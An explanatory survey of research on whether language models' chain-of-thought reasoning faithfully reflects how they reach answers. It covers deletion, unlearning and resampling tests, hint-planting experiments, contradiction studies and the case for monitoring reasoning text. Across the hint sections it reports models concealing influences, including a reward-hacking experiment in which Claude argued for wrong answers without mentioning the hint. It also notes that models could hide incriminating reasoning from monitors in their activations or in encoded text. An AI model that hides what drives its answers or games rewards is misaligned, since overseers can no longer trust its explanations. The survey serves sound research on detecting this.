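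To study model size, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute, how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models also changed their answers less often, and any given model changed its answers less often on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that reasoning becomes less faithful on most of these tasks as models become more capable. All the models predate reasoning models, which may write hundreds of sentences before they answer.

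### A capable model has less reason to change its answer

The ARC Easy result shows a problem with this conclusion. The model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so its two answers must have matched on at least 92% of the questions. A test that counts changed answers could not have found much reliance on the reasoning, even if the model did rely on it.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined the measure that compares answers with and without reasoning, using three families of open models. They suspected that small models often give the same answer twice because they favour a certain letter. To correct for this, they divided the share of unchanged answers, $U$, by the share of questions on which the model, without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled, $N$:

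$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

After this correction, the smallest models in Pythia, the smallest family, no longer looked especially unfaithful. But in the Llama 2 family, larger models still changed their answers less, so letter preferences do not fully explain the trend Lanham and colleagues reported.

Accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the normalised measure but only 2.5% of the variation in the original measure. The 74% figure led Bentham and colleagues to doubt that the normalised measure captures faithfulness, but dividing by $N$ creates part of the difference between the two figures. The division can give different scores to two models whose reasoning never changes their answers. If one model always answers correctly, randomly shuffling four options changes the letter it picks three times out of four on average, so its $N$ is 0.25 and its normalised score is 4. If the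 other always picks "A", its $N$ is 1 and its normalised score is 1.

The 2023 results still measure how much a model relies on its written reasoning. They don't show that the reasoning is false whenever the model could have reached its answer without it, and Lanham and colleagues write that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. For example, a model might multiply two numbers internally and then write out the same multiplication. Deleting the text would not change the answer, but the explanation would still be correct.

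### What a changed or unchanged answer can show

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that these tests also measure only self-consistency, because they compare outputs. A model's answer and explanation may come from different internal processes that happen to agree. When they ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed from test to test. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They do not claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness either.

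The objection is strongest against explanations written after the answer, which can't have influenced it. A chain-of-thought is part of the input to the answer, so when editing it changes the answer, the text must have had some effect. But the model may not have used the text the way a reader would assume. Tutek and colleagues, whose own test is described below, point out that a planted error can mislead the model into following the faulty text instead of the hidden reasoning it would otherwise have used.

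An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. In the adding-mistakes test, the model continues writing after the error and may correct it. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often restore an idea after researchers remove it, so a deleted sentence can return later in different words. Some steps are redundant. If two sentences state the same intermediate result, deleting either one makes no difference, even if the model needs the result.

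### Erasing a step from the weights

One way to prevent such repairs is to remove the information from the model as well as from the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) take one sentence of the reasoning and train a copy of the model to assign it a lower probability. They change only one matrix in each MLP, because earlier research suggests that these matrices store facts. The copy then answers the question with no reasoning in its prompt. If the answer changes, the information in the sentence probably helped produce the original answer. They count a chain-of-thought as faithful if erasing at least one of its sentences changes the answer.

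They checked that the erasure worked and did little other damage. On average, the erasure made the target sentences 19% to 72% less likely, depending on the model and benchmark. About 95% or more of the answers to other questions from the same benchmark stayed the same, and MMLU scores hardly changed.

Erasure classified 22% to 71% of the chains as faithful across four small open models and four benchmarks. The adding-mistakes test classified 16% to 65% as faithful, and its share was lower than erasure's in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Tutek and colleagues included only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' comparison would have counted the reasoning for all of these questions as post-hoc, but the stated reasons often seem to have affected the answers.

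Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on how many chains are faithful, because erasure can fail or leave the model another valid way to reach its answer. But erasure can also change an answer by accident, which inflates the figures. If erasing a sentence alters an unrelated answer 2% of the time, a chain of five sentences has about a 10% chance ($1 - 0.98^5$) of at least one accidental change. The figures are a lower bound only if such accidents are rarer than the faithful chains the method misses.

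The effect of erasing a sentence from the reasoning correlated only weakly (0.15) with human ratings of how well that sentence supported the answer. Sun has since developed a framework for assessing how reliable such faithfulness metrics are.

### Resampling long reasoning

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences, and most of those sentences could be worded or ordered differently. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore had the model write the alternatives itself. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they chose one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences each.

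To test a sentence $S_i$, they restart the model just before it 100 times and let it continue to an answer. They keep the runs in which the replacement sentence $T_i$ has a different meaning (written $T_i \not\approx S_i$), and compare those answers with the answers from 100 runs that include the original sentence:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

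Here $A'$ is the model's answer without the sentence, $A$ is its answer with the sentence, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the distributions of the two differ. A high value means that including the sentence substantially changed how often the model gave different answers.

By this measure, the most important sentences set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as when the model went back to try again. Calculations mattered less, but they mattered most when the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and forced an answer, as in early answering. The two results are compatible because, once a plan is in place, the model will usually carry out the calculation even if it has to start that sentence again, but it can't give the right answer if interrupted before the calculation.

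Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. These effects correlated with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 texts, but the average correlation was weak, at about 0.20. *Thought Branches* adds a stricter importance measure that keeps only the runs in which the sentence's content never reappears. Even this measure identifies only which sentences change the outcome, and a sentence can change the outcome without accurately describing why the model reached it.

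### Necessary and sufficient steps

Resampling needs hundreds of runs per sentence. A cheaper test, which works on commercial models with hidden weights, comes from Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They delete one sentence at a time and record how often the answer changes, which they call necessity. They also present each sentence alone and record how often the model still gives its original answer, which they call sufficiency. Their score is

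$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

so it is high when every step matters and no single one is enough. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. Results for four of them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differ enormously:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | SLRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
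| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |

Kimi's result shows that reasoning can be useful even when necessity is low. Kimi solved 2% of the problems when told to answer directly and 96% with reasoning, yet deleting any one sentence almost never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, meaning that the model needs to reason but doesn't need those particular steps. Kimi's high sufficiency is odd, because a single sentence from a worked solution rarely contains everything needed to finish the problem. Kimi may have solved the problem again during the test, in which case deleting a sentence did not deprive it of that step.

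Basu and Chakraborty credit the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but their evidence is thin. They classed the reasoning version of Grok-4, which scored low, as lacking such training. Its developer has not disclosed how it was trained, so they inferred this from its behaviour, which makes the argument partly circular. They also cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

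### Whether late steps matter less

A long text may contain steps that the model needs early on and others that it writes after the answer is settled. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the point where the change happens. They corrupt one step, remove everything after it, and measure how much the model's preference for the correct answer weakens. The preference, $\text{LD}$, is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. The effect of the corruption is

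$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

For example, if the gap shrinks from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. The NLDD is negative if the corruption widens the gap in favour of the correct answer.

Ye and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and bracket-matching, with 100 items per task. On GSM8K, Llama and DeepSeek both had average scores above 96, so their answers depended heavily on the reasoning text. Gemma answered 99% of the logic questions correctly, but its average score on them was −52.5, which suggests that its reasoning text interfered with answers it could already produce.

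They call the step with the largest effect the reasoning horizon and report that it lies 70% to 85% of the way through the text, after which further steps have little or even a negative influence. The evidence for a general decay is weaker than this suggests, because the peak on GSM8K was at step 5 of 6, leaving only one step in which influence could fade. Some step in any text must have the largest effect, so finding a peak does not by itself show decay. A second method for locating the horizon agreed only to within one step, which is a sixth of a six-step text.

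The design may also favour late steps, because the model has to answer straight after the corrupted step and can't recover. The forced answers in Bogdan and colleagues' study had the same limitation and favoured calculations over plans. Their resampling lets the model recover, and with it they also found stretches near the end where the answer was settled. They left out sentences after the point where the model gave the same answer in more than 98% of runs.

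### Reasoning many times and taking a vote

Developers can also use more computation by having a model reason through a question several times and taking the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency, but it is different from the agreement between answers and explanations that Parcalabescu and Frank discuss. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether this method makes reasoning more faithful, using 100 GSM8K problems and 1, 5 or 20 attempts at each. Mehta counted an attempt as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave when told to answer without explanation.

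With voting over five attempts, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, while its faithfulness score changed little, from 0.54 to 0.51. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%, but its faithfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.89. Mehta concludes that the effect of voting on faithfulness depends on the model.

The jump for Claude is probably an artefact. The answer without explanation comes from the same prompt regardless of the number of reasoning attempts, at a setting meant to make the model's output repeatable. Each reasoning attempt is also sampled in the same way, whether there is one or five. The average match between answers with and without reasoning should therefore hardly change with the number of attempts, yet it fell from 73% to 11%. Some results may also be missing, because an accuracy of 74.3% is impossible on exactly 100 problems. Even without these faults, the score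 would rise when reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one.

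## Testing reasoning by planting a hint in the question

Editing a chain-of-thought can show whether the answer depends on the text, but not whether the text leaves out something important. To test for omissions, researchers change the question instead. A model answers a multiple-choice question as it stands, then answers it again with a hint that points to a different option. If it switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch. A judge, usually another language model, then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The basic score is

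$$F = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option with reasoning that mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

Because the researcher planted the hint, they already know one real cause of the answer and don't have to find it inside the network.

This test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). It used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by always putting the correct option in the same position in the worked examples. According to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), models of that period such as GPT-3.5 wrote reasoning that justified the answer they had switched to and never mentioned the cue. None of them was a reasoning model, so the result left open whether models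 trained to reason at length would do better.

### Six hints and two reasoning models

Anthropic tested the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) by planting hints in questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It used six types of hint, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one.

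| Hint type | How it suggests an answer |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor indicates the answer |
| Consistency | The model appears to have already given the answer |
| Visual pattern | A mark beside the option, as beside the right options in earlier examples |
| Metadata | Data tags attached to the question contain the answer |
| Grader hacking | A snippet of grading code reveals the expected answer |
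| Unethical information | The prompt gives the answer and says the model has gained unauthorized access to the system |

Answers also vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the hint. Some of these chance switches land on the hinted option, and reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is then perfectly accurate. The study corrects for this by assuming that chance switches fall evenly on the available options. Let $p$ be the share of answers that switch to the hinted option and $q$ the share that switch to any other option. With $n$ options, the second group is spread over $n-2$ of them, so chance should send about $q/(n-2)$ of the answers to the hinted option as well. Removing these from the denominator gives

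$$F_{\text{corrected}} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{F}{1 - \dfrac{q}{(n-2)\,p}}\right)$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. When a hint is added, it switches to the hinted option 200 times and to each of the other two options 20 times. About 20 of the 200 switches are then due to chance and 180 to the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 45 of the 200 switches, the raw score is 45/200, or 22.5%, and the corrected score is 45/180, or 25%.

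The assumption is weakest when the hint is correct. A correct hint can cause a switch only if the model first got the question wrong, and a model that tries such a question again is more likely to give the right answer than another wrong one. The correction would then remove too few chance switches and make the model look less faithful than it is.

Averaged over the hint types, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as unauthorized access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't simply being brief. They also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

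Anthropic's researchers expected training on difficult tasks to raise the score, because a model that depends more on its written reasoning might write down more of what influences it. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude on mathematics and coding problems with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers regardless of the reasoning. The score at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training.

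In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. Claude learned to use the hints on more than 99% of prompts, which is a form of reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. But in more than half of the training environments, it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Often it wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model argues at length that fish is correct and never mentions the hint.

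Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, has since tested hints that are harder to use without written reasoning.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary models, using seven types of cue on MMLU questions. Their judge required the text to indicate that the cue had changed the answer, so repeating the professor's opinion was not enough. Random variation changed only about 1% to 5% of answers, while the cues generally changed 10% to 30%, so the cues probably caused most of the switches studied.

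One question was which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, a Qwen reasoning model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When told that a professor favoured the Hohokam, the model sometimes wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. At other times it just claimed that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds.

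This table gives the percentage of switched answers for which each model described the cue's effect. The last column shows the best result from any ordinary model.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning | Gemini reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| Black square beside an option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| Long argument for an option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
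| Answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The closest comparison to R1 is DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base model, and it described the professor's influence only 7% of the time. Reasoning models write two to five times as much text, which might be why they mention more cues. But they also did better on F1, a score that is lower when a model claims that a cue changed its answer and it had not.

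Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models learn to leave cues out because developers often train them with a reward model, which scores the whole response, including the reasoning. To test this, they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses with the same answer, only one of which described the cue. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o gave the response without the description a higher score 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the responses. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was rating how well each response followed instructions and was standing in for the reward models that companies use. The explanation also accounts less well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low scores, since Anthropic's further training rewarded only answers and the scores still levelled off below 30%.

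### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. The six hint types followed Anthropic's categories, but every hint pointed to a wrong answer. On average, a model switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of its hinted runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning attributed each switch to the hint. The reasoning did so for 69.7% of switches overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

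DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests three possible reasons: more explicit hints, a newer version of the model and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement. For instance, Anthropic's grading hint was a piece of code, while Young's explained in plain English what the grading system would accept.

The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only about 7% of the variation in scores. Young concludes that training methods and model families matter more, but 12 models from nine families are too few to separate these factors. The two DeepSeek models differ by 15 percentage points, and the two Qwen models by 12. Scores also vary widely with the type of hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the grading hints that influenced it but only 24.2% of the professor hints, so a single score is a poor guide to whether the model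 will acknowledge a particular influence.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

A chain of thought might include the sentence "The professor chose B, and my own analysis agrees." This mentions the hint but misrepresents its role if the model would have chosen A without it. Whether the explanation counts as faithful depends on the judge.

Young (*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 switched answers. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counted 74.4% as faithful. The second sent texts without such a phrase to three language models for a majority vote, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, the Sonnet judge, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint and gave the 69.7% reported above.

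| Hint type | Switched answers | Pipeline | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader hacking | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The largest disagreement is over professor hints. The pipeline called 883 of these texts faithful when the Sonnet judge did not, and the reverse happened only twice. To measure agreement beyond chance, Young used Cohen's kappa:

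$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the two classifiers judged independently. For professor hints, $p_o$ is 0.565. The expected rate is the chance that both say faithful plus the chance that neither does, $0.973 \times 0.539 + 0.027 \times 0.461 \approx 0.537$. Kappa is therefore about 0.06, so the classifiers' agreement is barely better than chance.

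The models' ranking also depends on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline and seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Young did not check the classifiers against human labels, so we don't know which is more accurate. The stricter standard is closer to faithfulness, because a text can mention a hint and still be wrong about its role. The looser standard may be enough for someone who only wants a warning that the hint was present.

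A judge can agree with human annotations most of the time and still be poor at detecting mentions of the hint, because most texts may not mention it. The judge in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* agreed with human annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the texts it flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the texts that did mention it.

### What the answer leaves out

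In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model in the same experiment chose the hinted wrong answer, searching the chain-of-thought (the thinking text) and the final answer separately for keywords related to the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

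A user who reads only the answer would miss most acknowledgements of the hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case, with hint-related keywords in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of cases had a mention in the thinking text but not in the answer. Where models mentioned the hint also depended on its type. Models that followed the professor usually said so in both the thinking text and the answer (58.8%), but those that followed a supposed earlier answer mentioned it only in the thinking text in 72.2% of cases.

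Young calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also count mentions of the hint that aren't there. The keywords include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which often appear in ordinary reasoning, and the thinking texts typically run to thousands of tokens, so some of the gap may come from their length. The prompt also asked the model only to select one option, so an answer that omits the hint may just be short. The results show how much a reader of the answer misses, but they don't show that the models were hiding it.

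### Contradictions without a planted hint

Most users never plant hints in their questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" They filtered out ambiguous pairs, so that giving the same answer to both questions would be a contradiction.

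In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it again said no, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. It answered no in 99% of 200 attempts at the first question and 63% of 200 attempts at the second. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might find it reasonable.

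Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models and one pretrained baseline on 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

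GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These rates are not comparable with the hint scores, because they are shares of all pairs, while a hint score counts only questions where the hint changed the model's answer. Some of the flagged pairs are also statistical accidents. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

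The model often changed its facts, for instance by giving a film different release dates in the two versions. Arcuschin and colleagues think the model leans towards an answer first and then produces reasons for it, since they could partly predict the leaning from activations recorded before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that word order might instead change which facts the model recalls. In that case, each text might accurately report the facts behind its answer and omit only the effect of word order.

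They also found a different failure on hard mathematics problems, where models sometimes reached the correct answer through a clearly illogical step and presented the reasoning as a proof. When asked about that step separately, the same model classified it as illogical. This failure involves no hint, and a reader who can follow the mathematics can see it in the text.

### What silence about a hint shows

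Reasoning that does not mention a hint may still describe everything else correctly. The 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people also leave out many influences when they explain their decisions, and that listing them all could take an enormous number of words. This is a good reason not to demand completeness, but a reader deciding whether to trust the answer needs to know about a planted hint, because without it the model would usually have given a different answer.

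*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes a more specific case that silence often means incompleteness. On three small models, at least 80% of switched answers came with reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint. The researchers argued that if the omission were due to selective reporting, more attempts should eventually produce a text that included the hint. They sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance of at least one such text in $k$ attempts:

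$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer and $c$ the number of those that mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the black-square and metadata hints, more attempts made little difference.

The researchers take this contrast as evidence of incompleteness, reasoning that occasional lucky mentions would produce similar growth for every hint. But the growth depends on how common mentions are. If each text independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentions it is $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 89%. At 0.1% per text, the chance is less than 2%. The contrast could therefore mean only that models mention professors more often than metadata. A user also normally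 sees only one text, and generating 15 others doesn't make it more informative.

Their second argument is stronger. They asked whether the hint reaches the answer through the reasoning text or bypasses it. Let $p_h(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the hinted question and the reasoning written for it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

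$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added to the question but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the original question is kept but the reasoning is replaced with that from the hinted run. For example, if the hinted answer has a probability of 10% at first, 25% with only the hint and 40% with only the new reasoning, the direct effect is 15 points and the indirect effect is 30. In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never acknowledged the hint.

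So the reasoning helped produce the answer, but it can still be false. If the prompt favours the Hohokam and the model falsely writes that they built temple mounds, that sentence may well push it towards the wrong answer, which would count as an indirect effect. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly describes hidden information nudging the choices a model makes as it reasons, while the text remains plausible and has few obvious logical holes. A reader can then follow the argument that led to the answer without learning why the model argued for that option.

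The model may also be unable to detect that the hint influenced it, because during the hinted run it has no record of what it would have answered without the hint. It can report that a professor favoured B, but Chua and Evans's judge required it to state that it would have chosen A without the professor, and it has to guess at that. Asking for a fuller account might not help either, since ordinary models did not describe cues significantly more often when Chua and Evans told them to include all relevant factors in their reasoning.

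Some evidence suggests that information about the hint is present while the model writes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used the logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers into a ranking of likely next words. In texts that never mentioned the professor, words related to the hint ranked in the top five at some positions, often near the word "answer" or at the start of a numbered step. The researchers picked out these positions because the words appeared there, so the result doesn't show how common this is. It also doesn't show that the model could have reported the hint's influence. Natural language autoencoders have had limited success in identifying from activations whether a hint caused a wrong answer.

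When a model mentions the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer, inability is a less convincing explanation for the omission, because the model has already put the hint into words. Developers could train models to mention hints more often, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns against optimising for artificial cues. A model might learn to report the kinds of hint that researchers plant and still leave out what influences it in ordinary use.

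## When the reasoning text carries the computation

A model can follow a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B" without writing anything down, so the hint tests mostly examine text that the model did not need in order to answer. On a harder problem, the model may have to write out intermediate results to reach an answer, and then the answer depends on what it wrote.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It distinguishes two reasons why a model might reason in writing: necessity, when it can't complete the task otherwise, and propensity, when it merely tends to write its reasoning out. When writing is necessary, the model uses the text as memory, storing results there and reading them back. Text written from propensity may instead report a decision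 the model has already made, and that report need not be accurate.

### How many steps fit into one pass

The argument that hard tasks require writing out reasoning rests on the transformer's structure. Each token passes through the layers once, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed at the same position or earlier ones. In a model with $L$ layers, a chain of computation can therefore be at most $L$ layers long before the model picks its next token. A longer prompt adds positions that the model processes in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the chain.

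Writing a token does. The model picks the token using the output of the last layer, and the token then enters the first layer at the next position. Korbak and colleagues point out that this is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. Once a model has written $T$ tokens, it can make one more pass for its answer, so the longest possible chain is

$$L \times (T + 1)$$

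layers. This is an upper limit, since a useful step of reasoning may take several layers.

The relevant measure is how many steps depend on one another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a model could do them in three rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two. Other calculations have no obvious shortcut like this. Suppose the model starts with 7 and applies a rule ten times: halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1. The sequence is 7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, and the model can't choose each operation until it has the previous result.

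Suppose a model can do three such steps in one pass. With only one pass, it reaches 34 and can only guess the rest. But if it writes 34, the second pass can start from there and reach 26, the third reaches 20, and the fourth gives the answer, 10. The three written numbers carry the computation, so if a researcher changed the 26 to 28, the model should write 22 next and answer 11.

### What the argument does not guarantee

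Serial depth guarantees only that some of the information behind the answer passes through the text. The model in the example leaves out six of the nine intermediate numbers. A reader who knows the rule can fill them in, but might be unable to follow such compressed notes in a less familiar problem.

The notes could also be in code. The model could write "cello" for 34 and "violin" for 26, as long as it read them back the same way. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could give its tokens meanings that people can't decode, but they don't expect this by default, because training on human text gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do. The model needs written memory because of its architecture, but whether people can read that memory depends on training. Earlier research suggests that language models fine-tuned with rewards for outcomes can drift away from legible English.

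Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can't carry the number 34 back to the first layer, because they look the same whatever the model has computed. They do add positions where the model can compute in parallel, which might help with a problem that splits into independent parts. A reader couldn't see any of that work in the dots. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler in 2023. Even if filler helps a newer model, it can't make the chain of sequential steps longer than $L$ layers.

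A text can also contain all the working for a task but not the reason the model is doing it. Deciding to favour the professor's answer takes few steps, so the model may never write that decision down, even if the argument that follows needs hundreds of tokens. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write only benign-looking reasoning on a hard task and keep the incriminating part in its activations. Even when a model needs the text to complete a task, the text may be hard to read or leave out part of the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate scores for legibility (how readable the text is) and coverage (how much of the reasoning it contains).

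### Arithmetic inside a single pass

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace what Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, computes within a single forward pass. When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". After the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude had taken two steps without writing them down, although the graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

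Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, giving a last digit of 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. The same feature was active in a journal citation, where the model could work out the year by adding the volume number to the year the journal was founded. The feature contributed to that prediction, because when the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

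When asked how it got 95, Claude said it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. But Lindsey and colleagues found the same parallel paths in the graph for this conversation. They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add through whatever internal changes made its predictions more accurate. Like the imaginary account of a program that looks up products in a table, Claude's explanation correctly predicts the answers to other sums but is wrong about how the model gets them.

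Claude wrote this explanation after it had answered. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, the answer could have depended on those digits, making the same words part of the computation. Even then, the text would not show how the network got 15, which might again have come from a lookup. A chain-of-thought can give the right intermediate results in the right order without showing how the model reached each one.

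Lindsey and colleagues also looked at calculations that Claude wrote before its answer. Sometimes the model performed the calculation it wrote down, sometimes it made one up, and sometimes, when the prompt suggested an answer, it worked backwards from that answer. For example, if the last step is to multiply by 5 and the user has suggested 4, a model can infer that the previous step has to give 0.8, and write 0.8 as though it had calculated it.

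This last case is a problem for tests that edit the reasoning. The 0.8 may well lead to the 4, so changing it could change the answer, and the reasoning would then pass as faithful even though the 0.8 came from the hint.

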